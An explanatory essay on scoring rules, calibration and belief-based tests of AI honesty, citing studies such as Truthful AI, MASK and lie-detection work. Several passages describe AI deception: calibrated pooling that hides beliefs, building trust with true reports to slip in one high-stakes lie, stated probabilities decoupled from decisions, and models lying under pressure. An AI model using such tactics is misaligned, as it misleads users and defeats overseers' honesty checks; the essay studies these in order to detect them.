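# Proper scoring rules and calibration as tests of an AI's honesty that need no model of the listener

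## Reports, beliefs and outcomes: the terms of the question

A probability forecast is a statement such as "there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow". One day's weather cannot prove it right or wrong, because an 80% chance leaves room for a dry day. Many forecasts together give better evidence, and statisticians have two standard tools for assessing them. A proper scoring rule scores each forecast using only the stated probability and what happened, with a formula under which forecasters expect their best score when they state what they actually think. A calibration check groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares that probability with how often the event happened, for example whether rain followed about 80% of the 80% forecasts.

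Much of the early work on proper scoring rules and calibration concerned weather forecasting, and researchers now use both on AI systems. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, for example, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained language models to attach a numerical confidence to each answer, and scored the confidence by whether the answer was correct. Either tool could serve as a test of honesty that needs only a record of what the system stated and what then happened. The assessor can ignore what listeners came to believe. People disagree about how much honesty such a test can secure, and about whether it tests honesty at all.

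### What a report can match

The speaker is the AI system or person who states a probability for an event, and the listener is whoever acts on it. The stated probability is the speaker's report. The speaker's belief is the probability it actually assigns to the event, and the report is honest if it equals the belief. The outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not.

A weather model makes these terms concrete. In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) study a forecaster who can gain from what the listener does. They illustrate their tests with a place where tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 0.8. A speaker who knows this believes there is an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and a 20% chance after a dry one. Suppose today is wet, the speaker reports a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, and it does rain.

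An assessor can compare that 60% with the outcome and find it correctly above 50% but 0.4 short of 1. Compared with the speaker's belief, the report is 20 points too low, and therefore dishonest. Whether it misled the listener depends on how the listener interpreted it. Someone who takes reports at face value will be less sure of rain than the facts warrant, while someone who has noticed that this speaker understates its confidence may correct the figure to 80% and not be misled.

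That dependence is the reason to want a test that leaves the listener out. On some accounts, to deceive is to cause a false belief, so a rule against deception forbids reports that would cause one. Anyone following or enforcing that rule has to predict what the listener will believe after each report. Suppose a speaker believes an event is 80% likely and thinks its listener always subtracts ten points. Under the rule, it should report 90% so that the listener ends up at 80%. If the listener instead takes the number at face value, the rule has caused the error it was meant to prevent, and the speaker has misreported its own belief. The problem is worse when a report goes to a large public, because no single number can correct for how every listener adjusts it.

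Economists who model such exchanges usually assume that the listener knows the process behind the events, or at least starts with a probability distribution over possible processes, and then revises its beliefs by taking the speaker's strategy into account. Jain and Perchet object that this is complicated even in simple settings and assumes a highly rational listener. The listener in their model starts with no such distribution and just checks past reports against past outcomes. Such a test is a listener-independent criterion, meaning that an assessor can apply it without knowing or modelling any listener's beliefs.

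### Paying for honest reports

The obvious scoring rule, which gives the speaker a score equal to the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, rewards misreporting. A report of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.8 if it rains and 0.2 if it stays dry. A speaker who believes the chance is 80% therefore expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 from reporting 80%, but 0.80 from reporting 100%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of the forecasting platform, gives the example of a fair die, where forecasters who think a six has a 17% chance score better on average under this rule by stating 5%.

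Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the U.S. Weather Bureau, was worried about this kind of gaming. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to analyse the weather, and that they may then forecast something other than what they expect. His remedy was to penalise the squared distance between report and outcome. In its present form, the Brier score for a report r and an outcome x is (r − x)², and lower is better. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's.)

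Suppose the speaker believes that the event has probability p and reports r. With probability p it loses (1 − r)², and otherwise it loses r². Its expected loss is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

= p − 2pr + r²

= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The speaker cannot change p(1 − p). The squared term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report has a lower expected loss than any other.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. For example, a rule that gives 1 point when the event reported as likelier happens, and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. A speaker who believes an event is 80% likely can do no better than report 80%, but reporting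 51% or 100% would have the same expected score, so the rule gives the speaker no reason to prefer the honest figure.

The logarithmic score is the other common strictly proper rule. The speaker receives the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which is 0 for certainty in the right outcome and minus infinity for certainty in the wrong one. The rule penalizes extreme reports harshly when they are wrong. By Metaculus' figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.009 if the event occurs and loses 2.3 if it does not. Gneiting and Raftery trace the score back at least to I. J. Good's *Rational Decisions*, published in 1952 and reprinted in 1992. The paper, based on a September 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates (Good, 1992).

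There are infinitely many proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery show that, apart from a few irregular cases, all those for yes-or-no events come from convex functions, which curve upward. Given a convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, a speaker that reports probability r scores G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the event occurs and G(r) − rG′(r) if it does not. If the speaker believes the probability is p, its expected score is G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), which is the height at p of the line tangent to the curve at r. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so the expected score is at most G(p), which the speaker achieves by reporting p. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report has a lower expected score. The function p² − p yields the Brier score with its sign reversed, and p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) yields the logarithmic score.

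The computer scientist John McCarthy published an early version of this characterisation in 1956. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had wanted to find a way to pay a weatherman so that he would reveal his actual subjective probabilities and also carry out the experiments his client would want done. He added that the mathematician Gleason had found an error in the paper affecting the case of just two possible weathers. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Leonard Savage used proper scoring rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, others extended McCarthy's result to continuous quantities, and Gneiting and Raftery completed the characterisation in the 2007 version of their paper.

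The proof that honest reporting gives the best expected score assumes that the speaker cares only about that score. It therefore does not cover a speaker with an outside stake, which is anything the speaker gains from a report apart from its score, such as the commission a financial analyst earns when clients buy the asset she recommends. The proof also assumes that the speaker does not choose the question. Choosing which questions to answer, or which facts to mention, is selective reporting, and a rule that makes each answer honest does not by itself govern that choice.

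If p is the speaker's belief, the algebra shows that the speaker expects to lose least by being honest, but if p is the actual frequency of the event, it shows that the speaker will lose least in the long run by being right. Gneiting and Raftery explain the incentive in terms of the forecaster's best judgement, while Damani and colleagues define properness by the true probability. Belief and true probability are the same number for a speaker who knows the weather process. But a speaker convinced that the weather never changes will honestly report 100% after every wet day and 0% after every dry one, and will get the same score as a speaker who knows the true odds and exaggerates them to the same figures. Language models raise the same difficulty in another form, since a model's answer to a factual question is either right or wrong once given. As Damani and colleagues note, the model may still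 be uncertain which, because it has limited information and computation.

### Checking reports against frequencies

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated speaker gives events a probability of 70%, 70% of them occur. An assessor collects the cases that received a given report r, finds the fraction o in which the event occurred, and takes the distance between r and o. Averaging these distances, weighted by how often the speaker used each report, gives a calibration error. Jain and Perchet measure the distance over both outcomes at once, so for yes-or-no events their figure is √2 times |r − o|. Researchers who test language models usually get many slightly different confidences, so they group them first. Damani and colleagues sort them into ten bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers.

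Jain and Perchet apply their test to three speakers over the same ten days, five of which are rainy. The honest speaker reports an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and a 20% chance after a dry one. It rains on four of the five days with an 80% forecast and on one of the five with a 20% forecast, so the speaker's calibration error is zero.

The second speaker reports only 60% and 40%. It rains on three of its five 60% days and two of its five 40% days, so its calibration error is also zero. But the speaker knew that the chance of rain was 80% on four of the 60% days and 20% on the fifth. Giving the same report to cases one knows to differ is called pooling. The exact match between reports and rainfall over these ten days was partly luck. To stay calibrated indefinitely, the pooling speaker would have to report 60% after two-thirds of wet days and 40% after the rest, and reverse those proportions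 after dry days. The frequency of rain on days with a 60% report would then be ⅔ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.2 = 0.6. Jain and Perchet prove exactly which kinds of blurring pass a calibration test.

The third speaker overstates, forecasting 100% after a rainy day and 0% after a dry one. It rains on only four of the five 100% days, and on one of the 0% days. The plain calibration error is 0.2, or 0.28 by Jain and Perchet's measure, well above the margin of 0.1 they allow in the example.

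An honest speaker who knows the process that generates the outcomes is certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever that process is. Jain and Perchet credit this result to Philip Dawid in 1982. In the short run, an honest speaker can fail a calibration test. After a single day, a report of 80% is off by either 0.2 or 0.8, so it misses a margin of 0.1 whatever the weather. Worse, a small sample can reward dishonesty. On one case, the plain calibration error is the distance between the report r and the outcome. A speaker with a belief of 80% expects an error of 0.8(1 − r) + 0.2r, or 0.8 − 0.6r, which is lowest at r = 1. The speaker therefore does best by reporting 100%, as under the naive payment rule. Part of Wu's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy AI* (2025), is about calibration errors that honest reporting minimises in expectation. Papers in the field call such measures "truthful", but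 "honesty-rewarding" is a safer name, since the property concerns the speaker's incentives and a speaker can be honest and wrong.

### Where the score and the calibration check part

The Brier score and the calibration error use the same reports and the same outcomes, and they can still rank speakers differently. A decomposition that bears the name of the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows why. It needs only the algebra of the earlier proof. Among the cases that received report r, the event occurred in a fraction o, so their average loss is

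o(1 − r)² + (1 − o)r² = (r − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first piece is a squared calibration error. The second is the uncertainty that remains within the group. Write b for the base rate, the frequency of the event over all cases. Averaged over the groups, o(1 − o) equals b(1 − b) less the average of (o − b)². Hence

Brier score = average of (r − o)² − average of (o − b)² + b(1 − b).

The average of (r − o)² measures miscalibration. The average of (o − b)² measures informativeness, also called resolution, which is how well the reports separate likely cases from unlikely ones. It is zero for a speaker whose groups all have the same frequency of rain, and the further apart these frequencies are, the more it lowers the loss. The last term, b(1 − b), is the base uncertainty. It depends only on the events, so it is the same for every speaker who reports on them.

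In the ten-day example, the base rate is one half, so the base uncertainty is 0.25. The table adds a speaker who always reports 50% and gives the logarithmic score as a loss, with its sign reversed.

| Speaker | Reports | Miscalibration | Informativeness | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Pooling | 60% / 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
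| Overstating | 100% / 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | infinite |
| Constant | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

By calibration, the honest, pooling and constant speakers tie for first place and the overstating speaker comes last. By the Brier score, the overstating speaker beats the pooling one, because it loses less through miscalibration than the pooling speaker loses through vagueness. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, puts the overstating speaker last because that speaker twice declared impossible something that then happened. Strict properness guarantees that a speaker expects its best score from honesty, but it does not settle how to rank two different departures from honesty. An assessor who compares imperfect speakers therefore has to choose a rule knowing that the choice affects the order.

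Brier already recognized that calibration is only part of what makes forecasts good. In 85 rain forecasts, he found that rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but that it fell only about half the time when forecasters gave 80% or more. He advised them to adjust their scale. He also warned that even a good match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies would not show how useful the forecasts were, since that also depends on how often forecasters use the extreme categories. His other sample, ten forecasts with rain on three of the days, fits the decomposition. In today's units, a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.21, which is the base uncertainty. A constant forecast of 20% scores 0.22, because the square of its ten-point error adds 0.01. The actual forecasts scored 0.095.

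Raw Brier scores from a desert and a rainy coast are not comparable, because base uncertainty differs by place. Meteorologists therefore often divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the local average, by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, however, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

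A speaker can make its reports more extreme without making them more informative, however. The overstating speaker's reports are more extreme than the honest speaker's, but both speakers sort the days into the same two groups, one where it rains four times in five and another where it rains once in five. A listener who had kept records could read the overstating speaker's 100% as 80% and its 0% as 20%, and would lose no information. The pooling speaker's listener has only the reports to go on and cannot make such a correction. The 60% report already matches the frequency of rain behind it, and it does not distinguish the days the speaker knew were likely to be wet from the day it knew was likely to be dry.

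## The case for judging reports by outcomes alone

The main reason for judging reports by outcomes alone is that an outside assessor can often find out whether an event happened, while it is much harder to find out what an AI system believed beforehand or how its statement affected the beliefs of everyone who read it. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) base a proposed standard for AI systems on this argument.

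### Narrow truthfulness and negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a standard of narrow truthfulness, which requires a system to avoid stating falsehoods. An assessor who applies it checks each statement against the facts and disregards why the system made it and how any particular listener reacted. The standard almost never requires a system to disclose anything, because the system can always stay silent. Honesty, as they define it, instead requires a system to state only what it believes, so an assessor has to examine the system itself.

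Evans and colleagues considered other standards and found them harder to enforce. A rule against damaging falsehoods would require the assessor to trace a statement's effects long after the system made it, and the assessor would miss people who never realised that the system had deceived them. A rule against insincere statements would require a way to tell what a system believes, and a developer could evade it by building a system too opaque to interpret. They also worry that a system could comply with this rule by coming to believe a convenient falsehood. The rule is also hard to apply to systems with many parts. If a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false, we might say that the company lied even though she did not. If an AI system works like that company, no identifiable part of it may have been insincere, but an assessor can still hold its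 developer responsible for the false output.

A flat ban on falsehoods would be unworkable, because neither assessors nor AI systems always know what is false. Evans and colleagues therefore propose banning negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, made when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Feasibility depends on the information the system had, what AI could do at the time, and the standards of evidence in the field. The system's motive is irrelevant. The particular system's ability is also irrelevant, because companies could otherwise escape blame by deploying weak systems.

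Assessors could decide whether a claim was negligent by comparing it with what similar AI systems would have said. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI hat seller which claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. If nearly every other AI system in the trade would have described the same hats more accurately, or admitted ignorance, the claim was negligent. This comparison fails where no similar systems exist, or where all of them have the same reason to exaggerate. In those cases, assessors could train a benchmark group of systems to estimate how accurate statements are, and count a statement as negligent if both the assessors and the benchmark group rate its accuracy below a set threshold.

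A stated probability needs different treatment, since one outcome cannot refute it. Suppose a system gives a 90% chance of rain on a date next year, in a town where it rains on 30% of days in that season. The assessors' estimate is 30%, and the benchmark systems give 40%. The 90% report is far from both and could well be negligent. A report of 35% would not be, because Evans and colleagues exempt any probability between the assessors' figure and the benchmark's, since it beats the benchmark. A confident report can be negligent if it is too low or too high. A speaker who admits to being unsure of the figure has more leeway.

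Evans and colleagues still need a model of the listener when a statement is ambiguous, because they would weight each reading by how likely listeners are to adopt it. The rating of "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" depends on whether people take "biggest" to mean height, which makes it true, or volume, which makes it false. A report of a 70% chance that a well-defined event will happen by a given date leaves much less to interpret. But they count only clearly wrong probabilities as negligent, so a speaker could shade every figure by a few points without violating the standard. Catching that requires a score or a calibration check over many reports.

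### What a misreport costs

The construction of proper scoring rules from convex functions, often called Savage's representation after Leonard Savage, also gives the cost of misreporting. For a speaker with belief p, the expected cost of reporting r is the gap at p between the curve G and its tangent line at r:

D(p, r) = G(p) − G(r) − (p − r)G′(r).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score it is (p − r)². For the logarithmic score it is

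p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

The table gives the expected penalty for five misreports under each rule. The two scores have different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Belief | Report | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.044 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.092 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.04 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

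Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for misreporting depends only on the size of the gap between belief and report, so a speaker who believes 80% loses as much by reporting 60% as by reporting 100%. The Brier score therefore penalizes understating a rare danger very little. Reporting a 1% risk as 0.1% incurs less than a hundredth of the Brier penalty for reporting a 50% risk as 60%. Under the logarithmic score, it incurs about 70% of the penalty for that same misreport.

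The same algebra is useful to an assessor who cares only about accuracy, not beliefs. Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a predictor's expected squared loss is its average squared distance from the true probabilities plus a variance that no predictor can remove. A similar result holds for every proper loss. An assessor cannot tell from one speaker's loss how much is error and how much is the randomness of the events. But if two speakers answer the same questions, the variance is the same for both, so the difference between their average losses estimates the difference in their distances from the truth. The assessor can therefore rank them by accuracy without observing the true probabilities.

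The penalties in these formulas can be read as losses to listeners, even though no listener appears in them. Gopalan and Hu use the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one in the rain. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1(1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9p without it, so this person should carry it whenever p is at least 10%. Suppose the chance is really 20% and the speaker reports 5%. A listener who trusts the report leaves the umbrella at home and faces an expected loss of 0.18 instead of 0.08. A report of 60% would have been further from the truth but would have done this listener no harm.

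Suppose a listener loses c by acting needlessly and 1 − c by failing to act when the event occurs. This listener should act when the probability is at least c. If the true probability is p and the AI reports r, the misreport raises the listener's expected loss by |p − c| when c lies between r and p, and has no effect otherwise. Averaged over listeners whose thresholds range evenly from 0 to 1, the added loss is (p − r)²/2, exactly half the expected Brier penalty for the misreport. Weighting the same losses by 1/(c(1 − c)) before adding them up gives the expected logarithmic penalty. This weighting counts listeners with extreme thresholds far more heavily, such as a plant operator who shuts down at a 1% risk of an accident.

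According to *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025), every decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1 yields a proper scoring rule with scores in that range, and every such rule comes from some decision problem. An assessor can thus apply a proper score without knowing what any listener believes, but the choice of score determines which listeners' mistakes count most.

### What calibration guarantees a listener

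A listener usually cannot tell how far a speaker's reports are from the true probabilities, but does not need to if the reports are calibrated and the listener has nothing else to go on. The umbrella carrier should still take the umbrella whenever the report is at least 10%, even if a better forecaster would have given a different figure. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) states the general result that, for every loss function, treating calibrated reports as true probabilities gives an expected loss at least as low as that of any other way of turning those reports into actions. Jain and Perchet prove a long-run version for their repeated forecasting game. Over all the days with a given report, a listener who trusted it could not have done better on average by taking any one fixed action instead.

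The proof is short. Take all the days on which the speaker reported r, and let o be the fraction of them on which it rained. If action a pays u(a, 1) in the rain and u(a, 0) otherwise, then taking it on all those days would have paid, on average,

o × u(a, 1) + (1 − o) × u(a, 0).

A trusting listener chooses the action that maximizes this expression with r in place of o. Calibration means that o approaches r in the long run for any report the speaker keeps using, so the chosen action ends up at least as good as every alternative. Reports the speaker rarely uses make up a vanishing share of the days and do not affect the average. The listener's goals enter only through u, and the argument works for any u, so the speaker need not know them.

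The guarantee weakens gradually when calibration is imperfect. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a reported probability differs by e from how often the event happens when that report is given. The listener may overestimate the chosen action's average payoff by up to e and underestimate a rejected action's by up to e, so the listener loses at most 2e. Averaged over all reports, the loss is at most twice the plain calibration error. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) credits this bound to Hu and Wu, who in 2024 defined a measure of how much any decision-maker could gain by correcting a speaker's reports.

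The overstating speaker from the ten-day weather example, who reports 100% after wet days and 0% after dry ones, has a calibration error of 0.2. A listener who trusts the reports can therefore lose at most 0.4 a day on average, and the umbrella carrier loses much less. On the five days with a 0% report, the carrier leaves the umbrella at home and it rains once, for a total loss of 0.9. Carrying it on all five days would have meant a loss of 0.4, so the avoidable loss averages 0.05 a day over the ten days.

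The guarantee protects the listener against misusing the reports, but the reports themselves may be worth little. If the speaker always states the base rate, for example, the listener has no regrets only because the reports offered nothing to act on. The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for the whole population but not for a small group of patients with a certain medical history. A doctor who knows a patient's history could do better than trust the number. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement, under which predictions must also be calibrated within each of many subgroups. Jain and Perchet's version of the guarantee also assumes that the listener's actions do not influence the events, and they leave the case where those actions do for future work.

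### Decision calibration

Calibration is much harder to check when there are more than two possible outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that sells a model for diagnosing skin diseases from photographs. For each image, the model gives a probability for every disease. Full calibration would require that, among images given the same list of probabilities, each disease occurs as often as the list states. The number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of diseases, and so can the data an assessor needs. The company's customers also have different treatments available and different views of how bad each mistake would be, and the company may know neither.

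Zhao and colleagues check only for errors that could change a decision. They start with a set of loss functions, each representing a possible listener, and a set of rules for turning reports into actions. The reports are decision calibrated if, for each loss function and rule, the average loss calculated from the stated probabilities equals the listener's actual average loss. A listener in the set then has no reason to act as if it had another listener's goals. It can also predict its average loss in advance, which is useful to a hospital that cannot follow up all its patients.

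Decision calibration is the same as full calibration if the set contains every possible loss function. It requires less data when the set is restricted to the loss functions of listeners who choose among a limited number of actions. Zhao and colleagues give an algorithm that adjusts an existing model to suit all such listeners, and the data it needs grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. In tests on skin-lesion images and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the algorithm led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods.

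*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that is easier to picture. For each listener and each action, the reports must be right on average over the cases in which they would lead that listener to take that action. If each of these averages is off by at most ε, counting all other cases as zero, no listener can gain more than 2L|A|ε by systematically swapping one action for another. Here |A| is the number of actions and L is the most that a payoff can change when the outcome changes by one unit. The umbrella carrier has two actions and an L of 0.9, so could lose at most 0.036 a day from an error of 0.01.

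Decision calibration requires someone to specify which of the listeners' options and goals to cover. It does not require a description of what listeners believe beforehand, so it remains a listener-independent criterion. But a listener whose goals fall outside the chosen set has no guarantee, and Zhao and colleagues expect forecasters to advertise the set so that customers can check whether it includes them.

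### An audit of a property website

Outsiders can check calibration without the speaker's cooperation. The property website Redfin labels some listings "hot homes", which it defines as homes with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks of being listed. Its algorithm is a trade secret, though Redfin says it analyses more than 500 attributes of each home. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) audited the label to illustrate their theory of how a penalty for miscalibration affects what a platform tells its customers. They tracked the status on the site of 2,150 homes in Cook County, Illinois, that Redfin had labelled as hot between 14 and 27 March 2018. They counted an offer as accepted once a home's status changed to contingent, pending or sold.

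Only 53.1% of the homes had an accepted offer within two weeks. Guo and Shmaya tested whether the true rate could be 70% or higher and found a p-value below 0.0001, meaning that if it were, chance would produce a shortfall this large in fewer than one in 10,000 such samples. If the homes were independent, the shortfall would be about 17 standard errors. Homes in one county over one fortnight are not fully independent, since a weak market would affect many of them together. But even if the sample were only as informative as 215 independent homes, the shortfall would still exceed five standard errors.

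A buyer who would rush to make an offer at a 60% chance of a quick sale, but not at 53%, would have made a mistake by trusting the label. Guo and Shmaya did not need information about such buyers or access to the algorithm to show that the label was miscalibrated. Their result does not show whether Redfin's staff believed the 70% figure. The company may have knowingly exaggerated, or its model's forecast may have been wrong for that spring's market. Anyone who judges reports by outcomes alone considers the audit complete without knowing which happened.

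The audit was easy partly because Redfin attached one threshold to thousands of homes. A language model may state hundreds of slightly different probabilities, leaving an auditor only a case or two for each, which makes the usual calibration error hard to estimate. Gopalan and Hu add that this error can change sharply when a speaker replaces 60% with 59.999% on some days. They list four desirable properties of a calibration measure, including protecting decision-makers and being efficient to estimate, and report that no existing measure has all four. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) describes work towards measures that an auditor can estimate from a small sample and that still limit the harm to any decision-maker who relies on the reports.

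### What Evans and colleagues concede

Evans and colleagues think people should want more from AI than narrow truthfulness. They also describe broad truthfulness, which requires a system to be well calibrated, open about the limits of its knowledge, clear, informative and mostly cooperative, and not to mislead with true statements. They chose the narrower target because the broad one is too vague to enforce, but they allow that later standards might also cover honesty or harm.

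Evans and colleagues give an example of deception that calibration misses. A system could assign 90% to nine statements that are clearly true and to one that is clearly false. It would be perfectly calibrated, but it would have misled its listeners slightly about the nine and badly about the tenth, which it could have chosen in order to mislead them. The Brier score, a proper scoring rule, would penalize this. The ten reports average 0.09, whereas a speaker who stated what it knew would have scored close to 0. But in a record of a thousand reports, a single false statement given 90% adds only about 0.0008 to the average. Evans and colleagues compare such a system to a person who is scrupulously truthful to win trust and then tells one high-stakes lie. They would keep the ban on negligent falsehoods alongside any calibration test, because an assessor can apply the ban to that one statement.

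The suggested remedy for true but misleading statements is to ask further questions. A user could ask the system whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind, or whether a known auditing firm would judge the conversation misleading. A false answer to either question could itself be a negligent falsehood, so the standard would cover some deceptions that it does not directly forbid. The remedy works only if the user thinks to ask and the system is willing to answer. To judge whether a true statement was misleading, the auditors would also have to consider what it led the listener to believe.

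## The case for judging reports by what the speaker believes

A person who sincerely gives a 90% chance to something that then doesn't happen has not lied. On the belief-based view, a speaker is honest when its reports match its beliefs. Outcomes are only indirect evidence of honesty, because how well the reports fit them also depends on how much the speaker knew.

Besides honesty and truthfulness, Evans and colleagues define a third property: a system is undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. They add that a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest, but when the reports are probabilities, passing a test of truthfulness does not establish honesty. The pooling speaker in the weather example was calibrated, although it reported 60% on days when it believed 80%.

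### Four kinds of speaker

Suppose four speakers forecast the same 100 events, of which 60 occur, and each speaker gives every event the same probability.

| Speaker | Belief | Report | Frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and calibrated | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Honest but miscalibrated | 90% | 90% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Dishonest but calibrated | 90% | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Dishonest and miscalibrated | 60% | 90% | 60% | 0.33 |

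An assessor who sees only reports and outcomes cannot distinguish between the two speakers who reported 60%, or between the two who reported 90%. The dishonest but calibrated speaker, which believed 90% but reported 60%, even scored better by misreporting. It expected a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.09 from reporting 90% and 0.18 from reporting 60%. But its belief was wrong, and the honest report would have scored 0.33 instead of 0.24. A developer could produce such a speaker by training a system's stated numbers to match outcome frequencies without changing the estimates that guide its decisions.

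The difference between a sincere mistake and a misreport matters to anyone who wants to correct the speaker or rely on it again. If a speaker's 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time, it needs better evidence or more caution if it was sincere, but if it believed 60% all along, it already had the right figure and needs a reason to state it.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, gives another reason to care about belief. If AI systems come to know more than their overseers, the overseers may be unable to check statements against the facts, but they might still check them against what the system believes. The study therefore defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, the kind of false statement that someone could in principle detect using only the model itself.

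This standard needs access to the speaker but no model of the listener. Many definitions of lying also require an intention to deceive, which Wang and colleagues leave out. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model names Toronto as the capital of France, the model has lied by their definition, though it probably did not expect the user to believe the answer. A false statement made in momentary confusion also counts as a lie if the model generally knows better, but a genuine error does not.

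### How researchers ascribe beliefs to a language model

Evans and colleagues suggest that a good method would ascribe beliefs that predict what a system does when it acts competently and that correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. In practice, researchers usually start by asking the question again without the pressure to lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the position it consistently states as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions the assistant got wrong, so that any false answer in a later role-play would contradict something the model had shown it knew.

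Repeating a question helps only if the second answer is sincere. A model with a lasting reason to hide something could give the same false answer every time. Researchers can make that deception harder to sustain by asking about related facts or watching what the model does.

A model's decisions are especially useful evidence about its probabilities, since it may state a number that plays no part in its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked the same models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability sums up all the model's information about the patient's condition, its decisions should not help to predict who is ill among patients given the same probability. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance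 of having the condition but diagnoses it in 20 of them, and those 20 turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its decisions then reveal information that the stated probability left out. The test requires no assumption about how the model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. In all 16 combinations, the models' decisions contained information that their stated probabilities did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the squared error of predictions by an average of 15% for Llama, but only about 5% for GPT-5 at high effort. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the discrepancy, so a model's probabilities can match observed frequencies and still omit information that guides its choices. Telling the models that their reports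 would be judged by squared error, a proper score, changed the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as little as repeating the question did, but changed Llama's much more. Yamin and colleagues caution that passing their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model.

Some researchers look inside the model instead. They train a probe, a simple classifier that separates true statements from false ones using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. An accurate probe may be detecting something other than belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough to identify a belief, since many internal structures could roughly obey the laws of probability on the sentences tested. It also considers whether the model uses the representation and whether the same representation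 works across different subjects. If the same representation does work across subjects, researchers could apply a probe to questions whose answers they do not know.

### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty measure knowledge, so a model that knows more looks more honest. Their benchmark scores honesty and knowledge separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and includes a pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate that fact. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft containing falsehoods and to stand by an earlier false claim.

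Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions. A second language model identifies the position each answer takes. If the neutral answers disagree or show no knowledge, the researchers record that the model has no belief. If the neutral answers agree and the answer given under pressure contradicts them, the researchers count a lie. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the model's belief with the truth. On 150 examples labelled by people, the automated procedure matched the human labels 86.4% of the time.

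Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lie rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63%. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples. Many of the other answers were evasive, which counts as neither lying nor being honest. Since the overall honesty score is one minus the lie rate, a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score.

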